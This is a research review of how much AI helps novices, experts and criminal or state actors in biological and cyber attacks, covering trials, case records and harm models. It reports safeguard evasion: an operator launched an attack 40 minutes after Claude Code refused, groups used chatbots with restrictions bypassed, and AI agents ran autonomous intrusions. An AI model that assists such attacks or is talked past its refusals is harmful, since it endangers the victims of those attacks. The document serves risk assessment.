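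The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but received no instruction except in safety. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

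The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In a companion survey, subject experts and practiced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, overestimating both rates and the difference between them.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent in the two groups. They calculated afterwards that, because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have meant a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

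Other measures favored AI. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the five tasks and allowed for differences in people's skill. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical similar task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. If 25 percent of novices could do a task unaided, the estimate implies that about 36 percent could do it with AI, with an interval from 19 to 66 percent. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one they had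 planned. It is still the best available estimate for novices doing lab work, and it suggests that AI helps them modestly.

The trial is limited as evidence about an attack because it left out getting hold of materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. It also used models that are now well over a year old. Luca Righetti, a co-author, wrote in reflections published through the AI testing organization METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, and that it settled a long disagreement over how much novices can do unaided. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running.

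### Novices on paper

Researchers have more often tested people on written plans and questions, which is cheaper and safer. The early trials of this kind also found no significant effect. RAND had fifteen teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a chatbot as well. Gupta and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, which often refused to answer. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Both groups did slightly better with the model, but the improvement was not significant.

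By 2025, tests of written plans were giving different results. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. Anthropic reported that participants who used Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and that their plans had far fewer errors that would have made the attempt fail.

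Zhang and colleagues then reported the largest effect in any of these trials. They gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight collections of difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Specialists without AI had already attempted four of the collections, and the novices with AI outperformed them on three.

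The design was less tidy than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically each did one long task, either with or without AI. Some participants in both groups had experience testing language models, which would make them better than most novices at getting help from one. The specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores. But a multiple lower than 4.16 would still be a big effect, and the bottom of the interval is above the 1.42 from the laboratory.

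Gupta and colleagues reached a different conclusion about plans when they tested an Amazon model before its release. More than 500 people wrote plans for attacks, 139 of them biological, and experts rated the plans without knowing which writers had used AI. One group planned with AI from the start. A second planned without AI on one day and revised the plan with it the next, and a third group never used AI. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if some measure improved significantly, by at least a tenth of its range, both for plans written with AI and for plans revised with it. The results for biology didn't meet this standard. The more skeptical of two expert panels gave the AI-assisted biological plans, on average, a 7 percent chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties.

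This test is strict and could miss a model that is good at starting plans but poor at improving them. Radiological plans still passed it. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the limits.

### Why paper and laboratory disagree

Zhang et al. and Hong et al. used mostly the same models from mid-2025, so the gap between their results must come from the tasks and from what participants did with the models' answers.

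Manual skill explains part of the difference. Some of what a biologist knows is hard to put into words, such as what a healthy culture looks like, and both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But people can exaggerate this barrier. More than half of the internet-only group kept cells alive and growing, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

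Bad advice was another cause, and a larger one than the first analysis suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. One step needs no manual skill, because participants choose components and a method on a computer before they start work at the bench. The original analysis credited 56 members of the AI group with the right choice because they had ordered the correct components, among others. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the correct components in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded in the end, which is 21 percent of the 56 but 41 percent of the 29, so lack of manual skill explains fewer of the failures than the original count implied.

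That figure is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows how the participants who chose wrongly would have done at the bench if they had chosen well. They may have been weaker in every respect. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Better advice can't improve participants' manual skill, but it can prevent failures of this kind, so a repeat of the trial with newer models could well find more uplift.

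A specialist might have caught the bad advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete, and don't know what to ask next. A wrong choice early in a laboratory project can also waste all the work that follows, while a wrong answer on a test made of separate questions affects only that question.

Many people also used the tools poorly. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using the same models, so some people must have ignored good answers or made them worse. More practice might help, but more use alone isn't enough, since the heaviest users in the Active Site trial did no better at the cell task than the lightest.

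Paper and laboratory trials cover different parts of an attack. If a harm requires only design work on a computer, the paper results are relevant, and the model's score alone may predict the danger better than any trial with people. The laboratory results are a better guide when someone has to make something physical, with an allowance for how much models have improved since 2025.

### Biologists with doctorates

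Trials with experts are scarcer. In his note for METR, Righetti explains that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because participants could do real damage with what they learn.

Anthropic has run some of these trials as written exercises. The Anthropic system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on that 2026 model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or biodefense. They were sub-experts, in the terms Ouagrham-Gormley uses for weapons programs. They had up to 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a particular virus. Specialists have already published such a procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole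 procedure.

Twelve people used Mythos Preview with its safeguards off, and their procedures averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Five runs in which the model worked without a person averaged 4.0, so the participants' training in biology added little or nothing to what the model could do alone.

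The groups were small, so their averages are uncertain. In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the earlier participants had four days to complete their 16 hours, while the later ones had three. The extra day or chance differences in who was recruited could make an older model look better than its successor, so a gap of two failures between models is weak evidence of progress. The comparison with the internet-only group is stronger evidence, but that group had only six members.

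In a second trial, ten biologists with similar training used the same model to devise a scenario for a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to work. They noticed that the model would elaborate on unworkable ideas without questioning them. People with expertise in the area, by contrast, could consistently build largely feasible scenarios. On this evidence, the model made knowledgeable people faster but couldn't replace knowledge they lacked.

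No published trial appears to have compared experts' laboratory work with and without AI. The indirect evidence is mixed. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. However, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to test and refine far more designs than before. A trial that only counts how many people complete a fixed task would not measure this benefit.

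### Do experts get dangerous help first?

The shortage of expert trials matters because novice trials may reveal the danger too late. An expert knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong and can already do the manual work. A model that is right four times in five is therefore useful to an expert, who will discard the wrong answers, whereas a novice will act on them. As models improve, they should help trained people with a given task well before they help untrained ones. That would make uplift for experts a *leading indicator* of widespread danger and uplift for novices a *lagging* one. If companies wait for a novice to succeed before they tighten their safeguards, they may keep releasing stronger models while partly trained people get past the obstacles that used to stop them.

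Past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in the sciences, and the FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

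One reply is that there are far more novices than experts, so a small chance of success for each novice may add up to a greater total risk. That affects how much harm each group is likely to do, but not which group AI helps first, and an early warning is useful even if most of the danger comes later.

A better objection is that the argument treats everyone with training alike. Some trained people are incumbents, while others still fall short of the threshold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly distinguishes experts in the relevant specialty, who mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, from experts in neighboring fields, who may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that it helps users most with subjects they know little about, although one warned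 that people also overlook more errors outside their own field. The people to watch first are therefore probably those with some relevant training and a few specific gaps, since a small uplift could take them over the threshold.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI helps experts more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the accuracy of biologists' answers rose by 0.88 points out of 10 with AI, and that of students' answers by 0.25. This fits the argument that experts gain more, but neither increase was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biological experience benefited more from AI in the cell task, but all their participants were novices, so the result is weak evidence about professionals.

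The results from tasks done on paper suggest a limit to the argument. An expert's advantage lies in checking and correcting the model. If a model does a task better alone than people do with its help, experts have little left to correct, and they get the capability at the same time as novices. Experts should therefore gain capability before novices in work that depends on judgment and manual skill, but not in work that someone can hand over to the model entirely.

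It also holds only for people who attempt the same thing. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to make weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The concern about novices came first, but it was about known weapons. The later concern arose in judging whether the model could help to create new ones, which is harder.

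An expert trial also needs a definite outcome, because almost any good model makes experts faster. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading, many models already give relevant actors "significant help" by making them more productive in general. Without a definite outcome, a trial could flag every good model, which is no more useful than flagging a dangerous one too late.

A null result with novices is weak evidence about people with partial training, so it isn't enough to declare a model safe in their hands. Novice trials are still worth repeating because each new one can be compared with the same baseline. METR's note proposes running large trials about every six months and piloting designs for expert trials now.

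### Each expert as their own control

Experts differ from one another much more than novices do. A biologist three years past the doctorate and a laboratory head with twenty years' experience both count as experts, and a trial with more veterans in one group would confuse the effect of experience with the effect of AI. A *crossover design* avoids this by comparing each expert's performance with and without AI. Everyone does two different tasks of equal difficulty, one with AI and one with only the internet. A randomly chosen half use AI for the first task, and the rest use it for the second.

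The order of the tasks with and without AI has to vary because people improve with practice. Suppose experts average 50 out of 100 without AI, AI adds 20 points, and having done one task adds 6 points on the next.

| Order | First task | Second task | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, then AI | 50 | 76 | 26 |
| AI, then internet | 70 | 56 | 14 |

Practice inflates the gain in the first row and shrinks it in the second by the same amount, so the two gains average to the true figure of 20. Gupta and colleagues used only the order in the first row for their revised plans and had no matching group that revised without AI, so they can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day.

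A crossover trial also needs far fewer people. Let *b* be the standard deviation of ability between experts, and *w* the standard deviation of one expert's results from one task to the next. If *N* people take part in an ordinary trial with two equal groups, the variance of the estimated uplift is 4(*b*² + *w*²)/*N*. In a crossover trial it is 2*w*²/*N*, because each person's ability cancels out when their score without AI is subtracted from their score with it. If *b* is 20 points and *w* is 10, the ordinary trial has a variance of 2,000/*N* and the crossover 200/*N*, so ten experts in a crossover give as precise an estimate as a hundred in separate groups. The formulas assume that AI helps everyone equally, and the advantage is smaller if it doesn't. Virologists are hard to recruit, so needing fewer of them may decide whether a trial can take place.

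The main weakness is that experts can't unlearn what an AI system has taught them. If those who had AI first learn techniques that add 8 points to their second task, they score 64 on it instead of 56. Their gain with AI shrinks from 14 to 6, and the average of the two orders falls from 20 to 16. In general, the design underestimates the uplift by half of what the AI-first group carries over. A long break between tasks doesn't fix this, since people remember useful lessons. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only the first tasks, but that makes the study an ordinary trial, which needs many more participants.

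Matching the tasks is difficult too. Two laboratory projects that look equally hard may not be, so half of each group should do them in the opposite order. A crossover design would also have doubled the length of the Active Site trial to sixteen weeks, and the models might have changed during that time.

Success or failure is a poor outcome measure for this design. If sixteen of twenty experts finish both tasks, only the other four can provide evidence about AI's effect. Researchers would learn more by measuring the hours each task takes, the number of failed attempts or the number of designs an expert can test in a week.

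A crossover trial with such measures could show that AI cuts the time a trained biologist needs for a harmless procedure by a third, but not whether the biologist can now do something they couldn't do before, unless people with the same training normally fail the task. An average can also hide a new capability, since AI might not help nineteen participants but remove the one obstacle that was stopping the twentieth. And because the participants are volunteers doing a safe task under supervision, the trial can't measure how many people with the same skills would attempt the dangerous version.

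## How to check the record of AI-assisted cyberattacks

No trial can recruit people who really intend to commit the crime it studies. Criminal hackers already use AI, however, and AI companies, security firms and criminal forums hold records of what they do with it. An assessor can use these records to check whether a sorting of threats matches what attackers have done. The main weakness of the records is that they have no control group, so they don't show how the same attacker would have done without AI.

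### Four questions about a case

For each reported case, the assessor should ask who the actor was, what that actor could do before, what the AI added, and what the company reporting it couldn't see. For example, someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the attacker as a single capable operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The AI examined hundreds of servers and shortened each round of trial and error, but the operator directed every stage. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator had a live attack under way 40 minutes later.

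CSIS judges that the operator achieved far more than would have been possible without AI, but doesn't say how much this person had managed before. The operator was probably an incumbent if the harm is breaking into one agency, but may have been a newcomer if it is breaking into nine. An assessor who doesn't know what an attacker could do without AI should write "unknown" instead of inferring it from the result, because either a strong attacker or a strong AI could account for an impressive attack.

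The fourth question matters because an AI company sees a customer's requests but little of the customer's history. It often can't tell whether an attack worked, or whether the attacker would have found the same answer elsewhere. If an attacker uses two companies' models, each company's logs show only part of what the attacker did. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no AI company has logs of it.

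A company's list of banned accounts is also likely to understate how many skilled attackers use its models, because attackers who take precautions against being identified are probably more skilled than average. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) quotes a seller on a criminal forum who offered accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Experienced members warned others that AI companies watch their users and told them to keep identifying details out of their questions.

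### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is an unusually detailed record of AI-assisted hacking. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, the nonprofit MITRE's standard list of attackers' techniques, and counted 13,873 actions across 482 techniques and all 14 of the list's broader categories. The median account used AI for 16 techniques, a range that might have suggested a mature and well-funded operation five years earlier.

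Each account also received a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to help with the request, and an interface that lets it act by itself |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm that the AI contributed to |

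Risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose a beginner with no harmful aim accidentally makes a dangerous program, and scores 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact. Multiplying gives 0, even though Anthropic would want to know about that account, while adding gives 45. The drawback is that the sum doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

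The score doesn't measure uplift either, because no part of it subtracts what the actor could do before, and the actor's own skill raises it. A government hacker who saved an afternoon's work by using Claude could outscore a beginner who could not have started without it. An assessor therefore can't tell from a high score whether AI enabled someone or enhanced them.

Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and checked how well it predicted what remained. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The best marker of a high score was using AI to move between computers inside a network the attacker had already entered. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap may come from the scoring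 itself, which weights such activities heavily.

Most accounts used AI to prepare for attacks. 69 percent used it to develop tools, mainly malicious software, and few used it much after breaking in. In the second half of the year, more people with low or medium skill began using AI during live attacks, which only a small high-risk group had done before. More specialized attackers used it to build tools for exploiting and controlling other people's systems. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 to 56 percent, and Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving to riskier work without needing more skill.

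They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the percentages describe this sample, not hackers in general. The weak link between skill and the rest of the score could partly reflect poor measurement, because Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would weaken the correlation. If only half the variation in the grades reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28. The data are good evidence that a provider can't find its most worrying users by looking for the most expert ones, but much weaker evidence that beginners have caught up.

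### The case for newcomers

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that less skilled attackers are catching up. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on his blog Schneier on Security, he writes that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and to whatever extent this was true, it depended on their skill. "Script kiddies" came to rely on tools written by others, and the number of possible attackers grew as the tools spread. Schneier sees AI as a much larger step in the same direction, though he grants that skilled people still get better results from it.

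Schneier's argument is also about intent. He points out that any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches the skill also teaches a code of ethics. People who get the ability without the training don't learn the code. One of his readers replied that long training also screens out impulsive people and those whose teachers think them dangerous. If that is the real reason, his conclusion still holds, because AI lets people skip the screening as well as the ethics.

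A case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 fits his argument. Someone sold ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have made it work without Claude, so the seller's production of working ransomware counts as enablement. It is less clear whether AI enabled the customers. Criminals sold and rented out ransomware long before they had AI, so the customers could already buy it from somebody else, and AI may have given them only one more seller.

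Schneier doesn't estimate how many newcomers AI has created, and early evidence from phishing suggests caution about assuming there are many. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked for a wave of attacks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023, then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the messages probably wasn't what limited phishers. According to CSIS, Microsoft has since found that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. Both findings can be true, because a better email doesn't help someone who has nowhere to host a fake website. An assessor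 therefore needs to know which step was stopping the attacker to judge what AI added.

Beginners also have trouble with AI's answers, as novices did in the laboratory. CSIS describes a criminal AI service, available for as little as $300, that writes malicious code and instructions for using it. Its output often contains serious errors, which less skilled buyers don't recognize.

### The case for the middle

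Because of the same difficulty, CSIS concludes that attackers with moderate resources gain the most. It relies on an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that these attackers are "highly likely to benefit the most". They know enough to check and use what an AI gives them, but used to lack the people to work fast or on a large scale. CrowdStrike's examples are North Korea and Akira, a criminal group that has hit more than 250 organizations.

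North Korean operatives get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They use AI to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews, manage their accounts and do the work, which lets one person hold three or four jobs at once. OpenAI has confirmed that operatives used its models for interview preparation and coding assignments. If an operative could hold one job without AI and holds four with it, the case is enhancement, and the added harm is the three extra salaries and whatever access those jobs bring. CSIS links the scheme to about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but we can't work out AI's share of that total because there is no figure for the same work without AI.

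CrowdStrike also counted 89 percent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, mostly using familiar tactics. Such a count would rise even if the same gangs started using a chatbot but carried out no more attacks than before. The company sells protection against hackers, and Dupont and colleagues warn that this industry tends to exaggerate. They cite a claim from MIT's business school that 80 percent of ransomware attacks used AI, which experienced security professionals quickly debunked.

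Dupont and colleagues analyzed 163 conversations among criminals about malicious uses of AI. The conversations took place on 21 forums in the first seven months of 2025 and included 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors. The researchers rated 39.9 percent of the conversations as low in technical expertise, 28.2 percent as medium and 31.9 percent as high. These ratings show interest at every level of expertise, but they don't show who gained capability. A conversation rated high may also have included beginners.

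The contributors were less impressed than the security industry. They mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 came up only once or twice, and members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots with their restrictions bypassed. They saw more promise in AI for fraud than for writing malicious software. One wrote that "good malware still requires advanced technical knowledge", then wondered whether he was just defending his job. Another, with some experience, called AI a huge time saver and found it frightening to imagine beginners with the same tools. Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity.

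Forum posts have limits as evidence too. Some contributors are undercover investigators, and people with a valuable method have good reason not to share it. The conversations also predate most of the AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own. But the posts are consistent with CSIS's conclusion that, in 2025, people needed some skill to get much out of AI.

### The case for established groups

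States have produced the most striking cases. In late 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that was probably run by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries, and its account is the only one that Guru and colleagues describe as reaching the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the AI carry out one stage of the attack after another and choose its next move. People still set the strategy and controlled the final removal of data.

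A group like this was already an incumbent at espionage, and nobody has published how many more targets AI let its staff handle. The AI also hindered the work at times by making things up, as Dupont and colleagues note from Anthropic's account of the campaign.

Other state-linked cases are more modest. Microsoft saw North Korean hackers use AI to study published software flaws and profile valuable targets. The Russian group Fancy Bear built AI into its malware, but CrowdStrike found no meaningful improvement in effectiveness or sophistication. The OpenAI and Google reports that Lukošiūtė and Swanda reviewed at the start of 2025 describe attackers using chatbots to do research, write simple scripts and fix errors in code. States may have had less to gain because they already employed people who could do these things.

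States may also have gained more than the record shows, because a government that uses its own models leaves no trace in an American company's logs. But investigators look especially hard for foreign spies and publicize what they find, which would make the record exaggerate the role of states.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, mainly forecasts enhancement. In January 2024 it predicted that AI's effect would be "uneven" across attackers and that the threat up to 2025 would come from improvements to existing tactics. Its latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. In November 2026 the agency told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years and named China as probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical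 infrastructure within two years* (2026). That forecast is about *C*′, the level an actor reaches with AI, rather than how much the actor gains from AI. China's level would be high even if AI had added little.

The three readings conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters look at different things. Schneier looks at how many people can attack, CrowdStrike at how much each attacker improves, and the NCSC at who can do the worst damage. The evidence up to early 2026 suggests that moderately skilled attackers improve the most, though much of it is security companies' judgment rather than measurement.

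More recent evidence is harder to sort. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. The attackers were using ready-made software that lets an AI agent run an intrusion, often with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers, so the leading AI companies would have missed much of it. The NCSC said these tools provided "an uplift in capability" but gave typical attackers nothing new. This is enhancement by the definitions used here, because the tools search more quickly and thoroughly for weaknesses that attackers could already exploit. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using the most popular tool.

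Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more flaws but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. If existing attackers are switching to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks can increase without a rise in the total number of attacks. A large influx of newcomers should raise the total as well, so an assessor should track both numbers.

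### When the model supplies the skill

All three readings assume that a person does some of the work, but AISI has also tested models working alone. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, it reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and its builders had not planted a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that this model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing about $50.

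Progress had been fast. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simpler 32-step network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. A security team might well have caught them, since the NCSC says the AI agents criminals now use are noisy and easy to detect. The extra access may matter less, because many real attackers begin with a stolen password. The result also doesn't mean the models can break into every system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests against real software and hardware the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones, and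 none of the most difficult.

Middling attackers gain the most only while someone needs to check the model's work. If a model can reach level *M* alone, anyone who can run it and leaves it to work reaches at least *M*. Their capability with the model, *C*′, is then roughly the larger of *M* and their own capability, *C*. Suppose an attack requires a level of 6, and a beginner is at 2, a middling attacker at 5 and an expert at 8. A model with an *M* of 7 adds 5 points to the beginner, 2 to the middling attacker and nothing to the expert. The beginner gains the most, and both weaker attackers can now carry out the attack.

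The formula underestimates experts, who can combine their own ability with the model's and may get further than either could alone. They can also run many copies of the model at once. In June, Guru and colleagues expected the software that attackers build around a model to become the main difference between attackers. By November, attackers could get such software ready-made, so even skill at building it may not separate them for long.

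If skill no longer separates attackers, an assessor has to look at what still does, such as money. At $168 a run, an attacker in the lowest tier of Zhang's matrix, with less than $1,000, could afford up to five runs, while one with $10 million could afford about 59,500. Almost anyone can pay for a run, so money separates a lone amateur from a state more by how many attacks each can make than by whether they can attack at all. These figures cover only the cost of the model, though, and a real network might take many more attempts.

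Access to the model excludes more people. AISI had versions without safeguards, which customers don't get. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most criminals would have to get past those refusals or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. The developer's own staff, or a government that can compel the company to cooperate, might not have to do either. An attacker also needs access to the target, which is much easier for an employee with a working password than for a stranger.

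The remaining factor is intent. Once a model supplies the skill, the need for long training no longer limits the number of attackers, which then depends much more on how many people want to do harm and can get access to the model. A provider can judge intent only from what people ask for, and it can't learn from the accounts it bans about people who were never tempted or who went elsewhere.

The record of past misuse can't yet show how far AI has enabled new attackers. Anthropic's data on 832 accounts ends in March 2026, a month before AISI first reported a model completing even its simpler network. A real shift would show up as break-ins at well-defended organizations by people with no history of hacking, with an AI agent choosing the steps. If those people use open-weight models, the evidence will have to come from victims' logs and arrests.

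## How to estimate which actors carry the expected harm

Trials and case records show how much AI can help a particular attacker. To find out which attackers account for most of the danger, an assessor also needs to know how many there are, how many want to do harm, and how much damage each would cause.

One argument on an AI safety forum starts from the assumption that one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could. That makes 300 would-be attackers among 300 million Americans but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates, so there may well be none in the second group. On this view, an AI system that helps ordinary people is much more dangerous than one that helps biologists. The counterargument is that biologists would succeed more often and do more damage when they did.

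Settling the argument takes a multiplication. For each class of actor, the expected harm in a year is

number of people × intent × success × damage

Intent is the share of the class who try in a given year, success is the chance that an attempt works, and damage is the average harm from a successful attempt. Each class's share is its expected harm divided by the total for all classes. Ordinary Americans outnumber biologists 1,500 to 1, so if intent is equal, biologists carry more of the harm only if their average attempt does over 1,500 times as much. Success rates alone could plausibly create a gap that large. If a biologist succeeds one time in ten and an ordinary person one time in 100,000, their success rates differ by 10,000 to 1.

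The assessor should add up the expected harm from all actors twice, first with every actor at baseline and then with AI. The difference is the expected harm that AI adds. The class of actors that accounts for most of the total doesn't always account for most of the increase, and a decision about an AI system depends mainly on the increase.

### Many steps favor the strong

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson ask whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They model an attack as a chain of *N* steps, all of which the actor must complete. In the model, actors' power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of passing a step follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones. The steps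 are independent, so an actor who passes each step with probability *s* completes the attack with probability *s* to the power *N*.

Sandberg and Nelson conclude that an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the likely source.

In a hypothetical case, ten strong actors each have a 0.9 chance of passing each step, and a million weak actors each have a 0.1 chance. All of them have the same intent, and each tries once.

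| Steps | Expected successes, strong | Expected successes, weak | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 6 | 5.3 | 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 10 | 63% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 100 | 94% |

Removing a step multiplies the weak actors' successes by ten and the strong actors' by only 1.11. The weak actors' successes overtake the strong actors' when the number of steps falls from six to five.

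The same thing happens when power varies smoothly. Let the number of actors with power *p* be proportional to 1/*p*², and let the chance of passing each step be *p*/(1 + *p*), so that an actor with a power of 1 has an even chance. For a chain of *N* steps, the likelihood that the culprit has power *p* is then proportional to (1/*p*²) × (*p*/(1 + *p*))ᴺ, which is largest at *p* = *N*/2 − 1 when *N* is greater than 2. With ten steps, the most likely culprit has a power of 4 and passes each step 80 percent of the time. With six steps the figures are 2 and 67 percent, and with three they are 0.5 and 33 percent. With two steps or fewer, the weakest actors are the most likely culprits. Other curves would change these numbers, but a longer chain would still favor stronger actors.

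AI can shorten the chain by doing a step itself, or it can raise people's chances at every step. The second effect is easy to underestimate because the gains multiply. If AI doubles the weak actors' chance from 0.1 to 0.2 at each of six steps, their expected successes rise from 1 to 64. An assessor who tested only one step would find a doubling, and applying that to the whole attack would underestimate the increase by a factor of 32.

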